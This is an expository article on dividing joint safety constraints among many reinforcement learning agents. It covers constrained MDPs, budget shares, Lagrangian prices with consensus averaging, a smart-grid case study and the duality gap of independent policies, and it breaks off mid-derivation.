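# Splitting joint safety constraints across large populations of reinforcement learning agents

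## Joint safety constraints and why they are hard to split among agents

A joint safety constraint is a requirement on the behaviour of a whole group of agents, such as a limit on the total power that a thousand buildings draw or a rule that no two drones in a swarm may touch. Each agent here is a program that controls something, such as a thermostat, a vehicle or a robot. It learns how to do this by reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that bring more reward. With more than a few agents, learning a single policy for the whole group becomes infeasible, so researchers give each agent a local constraint that it can check from its own state, its own cost or its neighbours' messages. Whether the local constraints together amount to the joint one depends on the form of the joint constraint and how strictly it has to hold.

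### From one agent to many

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards.

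Safety could simply enter as negative reward. The trouble, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is that an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose the collision if it expects to earn more elsewhere, or if it has misjudged how likely the penalty is. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. Each step yields a reward and also a cost c(s, a), which might be 1 for a collision or the number of kilowatt-hours used, and a budget d caps the expected total. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the form that goes back to Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

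maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

E denotes the average over randomness in the policy and the environment. Altman proved that in finite problems the best policy needs no memory of the past, though it may need to choose actions at random. For example, if a less rewarding route has a cost of 0, a more rewarding route has a cost of 2 and the budget is 1, the best policy takes the more rewarding route half of the time.

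With several agents, the model becomes a constrained Markov game. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) let n agents act simultaneously. Their joint action (a¹, …, aⁿ) determines the next state and a reward that all of them share. Each agent i has its own budgets and its own costs, which depend on the state and on its own action. The agents' safety problems are still linked, because each agent's action affects the next state and therefore every agent's later costs. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that crosses on a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the disturbed traffic can still cause hazards soon after.

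*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) starts from one cost for the whole team, a function of the state and the joint action, with one budget. It points out that earlier work generally assumes well-defined separate costs for individual agents. This is a large assumption, because if every agent already has its own cost and budget, somebody has already split the joint constraint, and the learning algorithm cannot detect any error in that split.

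### Why one policy for the whole group does not scale

The obvious approach, treating the group as one agent that chooses joint actions, gives that agent exponentially more actions and states as the group grows. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) uses a grid problem in which each agent has five actions: left, right, up, down and stay. Ten agents have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, and twenty have about 95 trillion. On a grid of 25 cells, ten agents also have 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations of positions. The learner still has to find out from trials which of these are good, even though a neural network doesn't have to list them all.

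Most researchers therefore restrict the search to product policies, in which the agents choose their actions independently of one another, given what each observes:

π(a | o) = π¹(a¹ | o¹) × … × πⁿ(aⁿ | oⁿ)

Ten agents with five actions each now need 50 probabilities per step instead of 9.8 million, but they can no longer coordinate their random choices. Suppose exactly one of two agents should go, and each should go half of the time. A joint policy can do this with a single coin toss. If each agent tosses its own coin, both go a quarter of the time, and neither goes another quarter of the time.

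The product form also doesn't make the best policy easy to find. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) reports that, in the worst case, a fully observed Markov decision process can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but solving the version where each agent sees only its own observations takes essentially doubly exponential time. Practical methods look for good policies without proving that they are the best.

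The most common way to learn a product policy is centralised training with decentralised execution, the approach named in Amato's title. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state, the other agents' policies and everyone's observations. A typical method trains a critic, a network that takes in information about the whole group and estimates how well the group will do, and uses these estimates to improve the individual policies. After training, the critic is discarded, and each agent acts on its own observations without needing to communicate. Amato adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the approach, and he includes any method that trains with central information unavailable at execution.

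This arrangement is awkward for safety. The simulator can measure the joint cost because it has access to everything, but at execution there may be no agent that can. Protection for the group therefore has to come from the individual policies or from rules that each agent can apply alone. Training also still requires everyone's data in one place. According to Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, that burden grows at least quadratically with the number of agents.

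### Four forms of joint constraint

The friendliest form is a **sum**. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues study buildings that each manage their own electricity use while the grid limits the total. They make three assumptions. Each building's policy looks only at its own state. Rewards and costs add up across buildings. And the dynamics are separable, meaning that no agent's action affects another agent's state, so that the probability of the next joint state is the product of the individual transition probabilities:

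P(s′ | s, a) = P¹(s′¹ | s¹, a¹) × … × Pⁿ(s′ⁿ | sⁿ, aⁿ)

The group's problem then reduces to maximising the sum of the individual rewards while keeping the sum of the individual average costs within the budget. The cost separates exactly, but someone still has to decide how much of the budget each building may use, for instance through a price on power. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions exclude a lot, including multi-robot coordination and road congestion, where one vehicle's choices change the travel times of others. In those settings a cost may still be written as a sum, but no agent controls its own term.

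"No collisions" is a **conjunction over pairs** of agents. The distance between the two agents in every pair must exceed a margin, and n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. The constraint separates exactly into these pairs, since the group is free of collisions if and only if every pair is. It can't be split exactly into constraints on single agents, because whether two agents are too close depends on both their positions. Kushwaha and colleagues name collision avoidance as a constraint that is not a sum of individual costs. Engineers can give each drone its own block of air, which is safe and purely local, but this forbids many harmless flights.

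Crowding limits concern **population shares**, the fraction of agents in each place or condition. *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2023) considers fleets of shared vehicles, where an operator may have to keep every district served. Some of these limits can be written as sums over vehicles. For example, a cap on the share of vehicles in the centre limits a sum in which each vehicle there contributes 1/n and every other vehicle contributes 0. But one of the constraints that the paper proposes requires a minimum entropy, a measure of how evenly the fleet spreads out. Entropy can't be written as such a sum because it depends on the logarithm of the density of vehicles at each place, and no single vehicle contributes a fixed amount to that.

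The least separable constraints concern the group's configuration. In one task from Zheng and colleagues, three robots must push a package around obstacles without letting it touch any. The package's path depends on all three pushes. In another task, four robots must stay in radio contact. Formally, the longest link in their minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the robots) may not exceed 3.325 metres. One local substitute is to fix a chain from robot 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and require each neighbouring pair to stay within 3.325 metres. This guarantees contact, but the chain is only one of 16 trees that can connect four robots, so the rule forbids every arrangement that keeps contact only through other trees.

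### On average, with a stated probability, or at every step

A ceiling on power can be enforced more or less strictly. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations that differ mainly in this respect. The weakest kind bounds an expected cost, as in the formula above. A chance constraint bounds the probability that the system ever enters an unsafe state, say at 1%. An intermediate kind requires the total cost of each episode (one run from start to finish) to stay within the budget with probability 1. The strictest kind requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability 1.

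Whether a constraint should apply at every moment or over a longer period depends on the harm. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues constrain a long-run average because momentary spikes are acceptable in the resource problems they study. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collision avoidance applies to each state, while a drone's battery reserve may be a constraint on the whole mission. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), every agent has several constraints on its own observations, and all must hold at every time step.

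A guarantee at every step implies the weaker guarantees for the same limit. The reverse is not true, as an example from Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. An agent can go left, which earns a reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. Suppose the limit is five units. A policy without memory that goes left with probability 5/6 does five units of damage on average, so it meets the average constraint, but it exceeds the limit in (5/6)⁶ of all episodes, about one in three. A policy that goes left five times and then right never exceeds the limit, but the agent has to keep track of how much damage it has done. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the agent's state. This is harder to do in a group with one shared budget, because the remaining amount depends on the damage done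 by every agent and no agent can track it alone.

When costs are discounted, a policy that is certain to fail can still satisfy a safety limit. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the expected discounted cost as "essentially" the probability of failure when the cost is 1 on entering a failure state. That is fair for early failures. But with γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 counts as only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so a policy that fails at step 500 in every episode would meet a limit of 0.01. Zheng and colleagues don't discount their cost, so a violation counts the same whenever it happens.

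Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected undiscounted number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number also limits the probability. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore keeps at least 99% of episodes entirely safe, but a budget of five gives no information about that probability. The conversion can also be stricter than necessary. If a bad episode typically contains 20 unsafe steps, the budget of 0.01 allows only one bad episode in 2,000, when the designer asked for one in 100.

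Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list the method of Gu and colleagues among those with per-step safety, but Gu and colleagues bound an expected discounted sum. Under their theorem, this bound holds after every update during training, which is valuable because many methods guarantee safety only once learning has finished. But these updates are steps of the learning algorithm, not time steps of an episode, and because the bound is on an expectation, a policy that satisfies it may still exceed the budget on a given run.

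### Two safe rules, one unsafe pair

Yang and Yoshida give a simple test of a split for a constraint that must hold at every step. Each agent i gets a set Uᵢ of permitted actions, and the split is sound if every joint action formed by taking one action from each Uᵢ is safe in the current situation. Sound splits can perform very differently. On a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles and two agents that moved at random, 72.7% of runs ended in a collision without any filter. Two sound splits each prevented every collision when the agents could see two cells around them. Under the cautious split, which often made agents stay put, both agents reached their targets in 5.1% of runs, compared with 92.9% under the permissive one. With three agents that saw only one cell around them, the permissive split also prevented every collision, but 41.4% of runs reached a point where it could provide no safe action.

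An unsound split can arise with only two cars. Gu and colleagues mention in a footnote a case where both cars decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Suppose each car follows the rule "enter only if the junction is empty". If they arrive together, both find the junction empty, enter and crash, although neither has broken its rule.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) begins with an example in which two cars can each wait (0) or go (1). The pairs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) are safe, but (1,1) is a crash. If both cars may choose freely, they can crash. If each may do only what is safe whatever the other does, both must wait and neither crosses. The best sound split lets one car choose freely while the other always waits, which permits two of the three safe pairs. The paper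 builds on commitments of this kind, in which car 1 may go because car 2 has committed to waiting. In the example, the team earns most from (1,0), so this commitment doesn't lower the reward it can achieve. If the reward later favoured (0,1), the cars would need a different commitment.

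## Dividing a shared budget: fixed shares, prices and agreement between neighbours

The easiest joint constraint to divide is a limit on a total. Let Rᵢ be the average reward that agent i earns under its policy πⁱ, and Cᵢ the average amount of the resource that it uses. The group's problem is then

maximise R₁(π¹) + … + Rₙ(πⁿ)  subject to  C₁(π¹) + … + Cₙ(πⁿ) ≤ d

The designer can give each agent a fixed share of the budget d, or charge all agents a price for what they use. Fixed shares need no communication, but part of the budget usually goes to agents that have little use for it. A price moves the budget to where it is worth most, provided the price is right and all agents have it.

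### Fixed shares

If the designer picks shares d₁, …, dₙ that add up to d, and each agent i keeps its own use Cᵢ within dᵢ, the total stays within d. With separable dynamics, each agent can then solve its own constrained Markov decision process without any information about the others.

Fixed shares can waste part of a budget, as an example with two agents shows. Suppose the agents share 8 units of power. The first gets a utility of 4x − x²/2 from using x units, and the second gets 8x − x²/2. With equal shares of 4, their utilities are 8 and 24, or 32 in total. The first agent's utility peaks at x = 4, so it gains nothing from more power, while a little more would still be worth 4 per unit to the second. Shares of 2 and 6 would give 6 + 30 = 36, the highest total that any division of the 8 units can reach. But the designer has to know both utility functions to find these shares.

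Planning researchers studied this problem before reinforcement learning researchers did, assuming that the planner knows every agent's transition probabilities. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) surveys their methods, with applications such as charging electric vehicles and spending an advertising budget. If each agent only has to stay within its share on average, a linear program finds the best shares in polynomial time. If it must do so in every possible run, the program needs yes-or-no variables for who receives what, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of agents. According to *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), exact methods for a joint budget are feasible only for a few dozen agents.

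The planner also has to fix the shares before knowing what will happen. If a car arrives late at its charger, the power reserved for it goes unused. Some of the methods that de Nijs and colleagues describe therefore reassign the budget during operation. One of them, by Boutilier and Lu, works out in advance what each level of remaining budget is worth to each agent, then redivides the remainder at every step. This wastes less, but the agents have to stay in contact. The thesis *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (2019) suggests keeping fixed shares as a back-up for when communication fails.

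### One price for everyone

The alternative is to attach a price λ ≥ 0 to the resource, known in mathematics as a Lagrange multiplier, and to add the unused budget to the objective at that price:

L = Σᵢ Rᵢ(πⁱ) + λ(d − Σᵢ Cᵢ(πⁱ)) = Σᵢ [Rᵢ(πⁱ) − λCᵢ(πⁱ)] + λd

For a given λ, the last term is a constant, and each bracket depends on one agent's policy only. So if every agent maximises its own reward minus λ times its own use, the group maximises L. If the resulting policies use exactly d, no other policies within the budget can earn more. Any rivals that stay within the budget earn at most their own value of L, which can't exceed the maximum, and at the maximum L equals the reward because no budget is left over. (Whether a price with this property exists depends on the problem, and with independent policies it may not.)

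In the example, the first agent maximises 4x − x²/2 − λx and uses 4 − λ units. The second uses 8 − λ, so together they use 12 − 2λ, which equals the budget of 8 when λ = 2. They then use 2 and 6 units and reach the maximum total utility of 36 without revealing their utility functions.

Nobody has to calculate the price in advance either. The primal-dual method alternates between improving the policies at the current price and correcting the price:

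λ ← max(0, λ + α(total use − d))

Here α is a step size. With α = 0.25, the price in the example rises from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, while total use falls from 12 to 10, 9 and 8.5. The agents exceed the safety budget in every round as the price rises towards the right level. From a starting price of 4, total use rises from 4 to 6, 7 and 7.5. It never exceeds the budget, but the agents miss out on reward they could have earned within it.

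Earlier planners also used prices. In a method by Yost and Washburn from 2000, which de Nijs and colleagues explain, a central program sends prices to the agents. The agents plan against these prices in parallel, and each returns a policy with its expected reward and budget use. From all the policies received so far, the program picks the best mix that keeps expected use within the budget, then computes new prices from that mix. These steps repeat until the prices stop changing. Each agent then draws one policy from its part of the mix and follows it to the end.

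All these schemes need somebody who knows the total. If agents keep prices of their own instead, the prices can be wrong in two ways, as the example shows:

| Prices of the two agents | Units used | Total use (budget 8) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 8 | 12 | 40 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 6 | 9 | 37.5 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 6.5 | 9 | 37.75 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 and 6 | 8 | 36 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 and 5 | 8 | 35 |
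| 0 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 8 | 32 |

With prices of 1 and 2, the agents use 9 units and exceed the budget. If they agree on the average price, 1.5, they still use 9. Prices of 1 and 3 keep them within the budget, and the disagreement lowers utility by only one unit. In this example, where both agents respond equally to a change in price, the budget holds whenever the average price is at least 2, and disagreement only affects how the power is divided. Agreement alone therefore doesn't ensure safety, because the agents can agree on a price that is too low.

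### Policies that take the price as an input

In the example, a small change in price causes a small change in use. Learned policies can respond far more abruptly, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a single agent that monitors two regions. The agent can move from a base to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

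No fixed price leads a learner to this policy. The requirements are minimums, so a price acts as a bonus for time spent in a region. Time at the base earns 1 per step. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent's best policy is to return to the base at once. It then spends half of its time there, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy is to stay in that region forever. If both bonuses equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the learner has no reason to prefer the right one.

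Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by including the price in the state that the policy observes, a method they call state augmentation. During training, the policy learns the best response to each of many different prices. In operation, the policy stays fixed while the price keeps changing. When the agent has neglected region 1, the bonus for region 1 rises until the policy sends the agent there, and then the bonus falls. As long as the price doesn't hit zero, it is proportional to the accumulated shortfall, so it acts as a memory of that shortfall.

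They prove that, with probability 1, the run's long-run averages meet every requirement. Its expected reward is within αB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss or exceed a requirement. The theorem assumes that some policy meets all requirements with room to spare, and that the averages measured between price updates are unbiased estimates of the policy's long-run averages. The guarantee applies to the whole run with its changing prices. If an engineer stopped the updates and kept the last policy, the agent might stay in one region forever.

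An ordinary primal-dual learner also switches back and forth, but it has to relearn its behaviour after each price change. In the monitoring problem, one bonus passed 1 after about 382,000 training runs, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The policy with the price as an input switched immediately. In a larger version with four regions and minimum shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

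An agent can also remember past constraint use without a price. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running record of that use to the state, much as Castellano and colleagues do with the remaining budget. When the budget is shared, no agent can keep such a record alone. A price, however, is a single number, so agents can each hold a copy and bring the copies into line by averaging.

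### Agreeing on the price with neighbours

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues extend state augmentation to groups in this way. They train each policy separately, offline, on the reward minus λ times the agent's own use, with λ as an input. In operation, agent i holds its own price λᵢ, starting at 0, and repeats three steps:

1. It acts according to its own state and λᵢ, and measures how much of the resource it has just used, xᵢ.
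2. It corrects its price: λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α(xᵢ − d/n)).
3. It moves its price towards the average price of its neighbours, λᵢ ← λᵢ − β(λᵢ − neighbours' average), in one or more rounds.

No agent learns the total. The second step compares the agent's use with an equal share of the budget, d/n, so without the third step each agent would enforce that equal share on itself. In the two-agent example, the first agent's price would then settle at 0 and the second's at 4, with 4 units each and a utility of 32, the same result as equal fixed shares.

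If the two agents average their prices fully after each correction, they are no longer held to equal shares. Their common price changes by α times the average of x₁ − 4 and x₂ − 4, which is α(x₁ + x₂ − 8)/2. It therefore stops changing when total use is 8, however the agents divide it, and settles at 2. With weak averaging, the result lies between equal shares and a common price. If α and β are both 0.01 and there is one round of averaging per correction, the prices in the example settle near 1.34 and 2.66. Total use is still 8, and total utility is about 35.6.

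Under this design, an agent that loses contact goes back to enforcing its equal share. If the network splits in two, each part enforces the combined shares of its members, as long as the averaging weighs them equally. In both cases, the enforced shares still add up to d. This back-up is built into the method, whereas planners have to add one separately. However, an equal share may be too small for some agents to do their work.

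Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that repeated averaging of this kind leads to a weighted mean, in which an agent with twice as many neighbours counts twice as much. The corrections then no longer add up to the joint constraint, so the agents can agree on a price and still exceed the budget. Take three agents in a line with a budget of 12, where two have the first utility function from the example and the third, which has higher demand, has the second. The right price is 4/3. If the high-demand agent is at one end, the agents agree on a price of 1 and use 13 units. If it is in the middle, they agree on a price of 2 and use only 10.

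Weights that add up to 1 for every sender as well as for every receiver avoid this error because they preserve the plain average. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) assumes such weights. Its agents learn policies and prices at the same time, averaging their prices before correcting them. If the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule, disagreement between the prices vanishes with probability 1. However, unlike the method of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, this one requires every agent to observe the global state and everyone's actions.

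Neighbours may also exchange prices when they share no budget. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent its own constraint, as Gu and colleagues do, and its own price. Each agent keeps estimates of the other agents' prices and takes their constraints into account when it improves its policy. The estimates converge to the individual prices, which can remain different from agent to agent.

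### How far the budget can be exceeded

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues bound the damage in two stages. First, the distance δ between the agents' prices and their weighted mean λ̄ is eventually at most

δ ≤ ρᵐασ / (1 − ρᵐ)

where m is the number of averaging rounds per correction, σ measures how much the agents' use differs, and ρ is a number below 1 that is smaller when averaging works faster. Then total use satisfies

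total use ≤ d + K(√n·δ + n|λ̄ − λ*|) + n·e

Here λ* is the price that a central controller would find, K is the most one agent's use can change per unit of price, and e is the error of the learned policies. The bound has one term each for disagreement between the agents, agreement on the wrong price, and imperfect learning. In the two-agent example, K is 1 and e is 0. A common price of 1.5 gives a bound of 8 + 2 × 0.5 = 9, which equals the agents' actual use. Prices of 1 and 2 give a bound of 10, while the agents use 9.

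More averaging rounds and smaller price steps shrink the disagreement term but don't affect the other two. To remove the middle term, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues assume that λ̄ approaches λ*, which they say holds with standard shrinking step sizes. It doesn't hold in the three-agent line, where the weights make the agents settle on 1 or 2 instead of 4/3, and smaller steps only bring them closer to those wrong values. Their experiments use a fixed step size, so they don't claim that the term vanishes there.

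The constant K is the other weak point. If K is finite, use never jumps when the price changes slightly. But in the monitoring problem the best policy jumps at a price of 1, which is why Calvo-Fullana and colleagues needed state augmentation. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that jumps occur in finite problems solved exactly, but reply that neural networks respond smoothly to their inputs. That describes the learned policies, while their assumption is about the best ones. A smooth network must differ substantially from the best policy at prices near a jump, so the difficulty moves from K into the learning error e.

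### Seven buildings and a power limit

The test case is a district of buildings with solar panels and batteries. Each building's agent observes its demand, its battery charge and the current electricity tariff, and decides how much power to draw from the grid and from the battery. It can also postpone demand. Its reward is the negative of its electricity bill. The joint constraint limits the average total draw from the grid to 27% of peak demand. A local constraint requires each building to meet all of its demand on average. Each building updates its own multiplier ν for this constraint without sharing it, and the theorems don't cover ν.

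The main tests use seven buildings in two weakly connected groups. One building in each group has twice the demand of the others. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues train only two policies, one for each type of building, and training both takes under 27 minutes in total. Both price steps are 0.01, with one round of averaging per time step.

Without averaging, the seven buildings kept to the grid limit over 3,000 time steps by postponing more and more demand, and their bills were higher. The prices of the two high-demand buildings climbed to 15, the highest value allowed. With averaging, the prices converged and the backlog stayed stable. Averaging kept the backlog stable at limits of 30% and 40% of peak demand, where buildings without it failed, but even averaging found no solution at 20%.

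The experiment by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues shows that equal shares fail when demand is unequal, but not that consensus on prices is necessary for feasibility, as they conclude. Without averaging, each building's update enforces an equal share of the budget, and a building with double demand may be unable to serve it from that share. One of its multipliers then pushes it to cut its grid use while the other pushes it to work off the backlog. The joint limit held throughout, but the buildings' own work suffered. The test doesn't include fixed shares in proportion to demand, which a designer could set in advance and which might have worked without any communication. Prices would still have an advantage where demand shifts unpredictably.

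The distributed version did almost as well as a central controller that sees total use at every step. Over ten pairs of runs with matching random seeds, its energy cost was 0.086% higher on average, or about $749 on a bill of $872,000. Both versions met the grid limit in every run. Since the central controller uses the same policies and the same kind of price update, the comparison measures how much performance is lost by not knowing total use. It doesn't measure the distance to the best possible solution, and the researchers don't claim that their method is optimal in general.

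The price reached 1.49 in the distributed version and 2.11 in the central one, yet total use was 44.89 kWh in both. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies are robust to errors in the price. The explanation may simply be that if every building must meet its demand on average, and the batteries supply about as much energy in both cases, the draw from the grid has to be about the same whatever λ is. Each building's ν can offset the difference in λ. An error of this size would matter more where agents are free to use less. In the two-agent example, a common price that is 0.62 too low leads to 1.24 units of excess use. The cause of the price difference is not known, but it could be the weighting by number of neighbours, since the central controller uses a plain average.

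Total use was also well below the limit of 47.14 kWh, although the price stayed positive. In the two-agent example, the price would fall until the agents used the whole budget. In the district, however, demand fluctuates and the price can't go below zero, so hours of low use only partly offset later hours of high use. This probably makes the method somewhat more cautious than its formula suggests.

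The violation bound is too loose to explain why the limit held. The measured value of K is at most 8.44 kWh per unit of price, which makes the disagreement term about 22.3δ for seven buildings. Even if every building were directly connected to every other, the step sizes used here would only guarantee that δ is below about 0.85σ. The bound would then allow an excess of roughly 19σ, so if σ were 2.5 kWh, the buildings could draw twice the limit without exceeding the bound. The observed margin of 2.25 kWh is consistent with the theory, as Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say, but so is any run that stays within the limit, because the theory only bounds the excess from above.

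With fixed prices, performance was very sensitive to the choice of λ and ν. The researchers trained 414 models, each for one fixed pair that the policy couldn't observe. Only seven pairs kept to the grid limit without a growing backlog, and their values of λ ranged from 6 to 15, far above the average of 1.49 in the adaptive runs. This is good evidence for adjusting the price during operation. The researchers then tested four established multi-agent algorithms with one of the seven pairs. Two stayed near the limit and two exceeded it, but all four used fixed prices, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do with adaptive ones.

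The same two policies worked without retraining for up to 1,000 agents. Running time grew in proportion to the number of agents, and the prices still converged to a common value. The published results for these larger groups cover running time and agreement on the price, but the detailed comparison of cost and grid use with a central controller covers only the seven buildings. In the bound, the terms for a wrong price and for learning errors grow in proportion to n. If the budget also grows in proportion to n, the possible excess stays a constant percentage of the budget.

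### A limit on the average does not cap the peaks

The stated purpose of the limit in the smart-grid tests is to avoid critical peaks, but the constraint applies to average use. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023) examine this weakness in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, for buildings that share a connection to the power network. They show that the usual primal-dual method bounds only a discounted average of the constraint function.

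Their remedy is to change what the price applies to. If the penalty is 1 whenever the limit is exceeded and 0 otherwise, the same method bounds the discounted share of time spent above the limit. If the penalty is the size of the excess, it bounds the severity of the worst cases. For example, if the average excess over a threshold is at most 0.5 kWh, average use during the worst 10% of the time is at most 5 kWh above that threshold.

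Prices were attractive for large groups because total use is a sum over agents. These penalties lose that advantage because they depend on whether the total exceeds the limit, which can't be written as such a sum. When the district is just below its limit, switching on one more kettle in any building can cause a violation, and a building's own meter can't show this. Tabas and colleagues therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution.

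Another option is to keep the sum and lower the budget. *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* does this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its average. If each of n agents independently uses between 0 and 1 unit at a given moment, the total exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/n). To keep this probability below 1%, the designer has to hold back about 4.8 units with ten agents, nearly half of the most they could use, and about 48 units with a thousand agents, less than 5% of the most they could use. De Nijs and colleagues report that the bound is loose in practice, so the designer holds back more than necessary, and that a relaxed version based on simulations no longer gives a strict guarantee.

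A large population makes safety easier to achieve, but only if the agents' use is independent. Buildings in one district share the same weather, so a heatwave raises demand in all of them at once. Agents that respond to a common price also tend to change their use together.

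## When prices fail: the duality gap of independent policies

A price can steer a group of agents to its best policies only if those policies are the agents' best response to some price. With a single agent, the value calculated at the right price always equals the best value a feasible policy can reach, but with several agents that choose independently, the two values can differ, even if every agent sees the whole state and all agree on the price.

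### Why prices work for one agent

The occupancy measure of a policy, ν(s, a), is the discounted share of time that it spends in state s taking action a:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected total reward is the sum of r(s, a)ν(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. The expected cost has the same form, with c in place of r. Both are therefore linear in ν, although they depend on the policy in a complicated way.

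The possible occupancy measures also form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is possible too. An agent with a fast policy and a safe policy can mix them by tossing a coin at the start and following the chosen policy to the end. A policy that randomises at each step can produce the same mixture without remembering the toss. The constrained problem is then a linear programme, solvable in polynomial time.

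As with the shared budget, the maximum of the Lagrangian L at any price λ is an upper bound on what the agent can earn within the budget. The duality gap Δ is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best reward within the budget:

Δ = min_λ max_π L(π, λ) − max_π min_λ L(π, λ)

Strong duality means that Δ = 0. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for a single agent with a general class of policies. The result requires one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a single-agent example with a positive gap, in which the policy must be safe for a range of transition probabilities. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to one value.

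Proofs about prices usually also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet every constraint with room to spare. In a convex problem, this ensures that a finite price is enough.

### Independent choices break convexity

With several agents, a policy for the whole group still has a linear value and a convex set of occupancy measures. The trouble comes from restricting the search to product policies, as Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show. They prove that an occupancy measure belongs to a product policy if and only if, for every state s, joint action a and agent i,

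ν(s, a) · ν(s) = ν(s, aⁱ) · ν(s, a⁻ⁱ)

Here ν(s) is the share of time spent in state s, ν(s, aⁱ) is the share spent in s with agent i taking its part of the joint action a, and ν(s, a⁻ⁱ) is the share spent in s with all the other agents taking theirs. Both sides multiply unknowns together, so the equations are quadratic.

The set of product policies is not convex, even with two agents and a single state. "Both always choose 0" and "both always choose 1" are product policies, but an equal mixture of the two is not, because it requires a shared coin toss, which independent agents don't have.

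Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems that combine linear and quadratic equations in this way. Neither safety constraints nor multiple agents make the problem hard on their own. With a single agent, the constrained problem is a linear programme. A team without safety constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, which standard methods can find.

### A gap of 3/4

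Example 1 in the paper has one state and two agents, each of which chooses 0 or 1. They earn 1 when their actions match. The first of two safety scores is 1 when both agents choose 0, and the second is 1 when both choose 1. Each score is 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 1/2, and each score must reach a discounted total of at least 1/8. As in the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, a price on a minimum requirement acts as a bonus.

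Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second agent choose 0. The problem is then

maximise 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)  subject to  2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8

The best choices are p = q = 1/4 and, by symmetry, p = q = 3/4. At (1/4, 1/4), both agents choose 0 with probability 1/16, which just meets the first threshold, and both choose 1 with probability 9/16. They fail to match with the remaining probability of 3/8. Their expected total reward is 5/4.

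With bonuses λ₁ and λ₂, the agents maximise

L = 2pq(1 + λ₁) + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)(1 + λ₂) − (λ₁ + λ₂)/8

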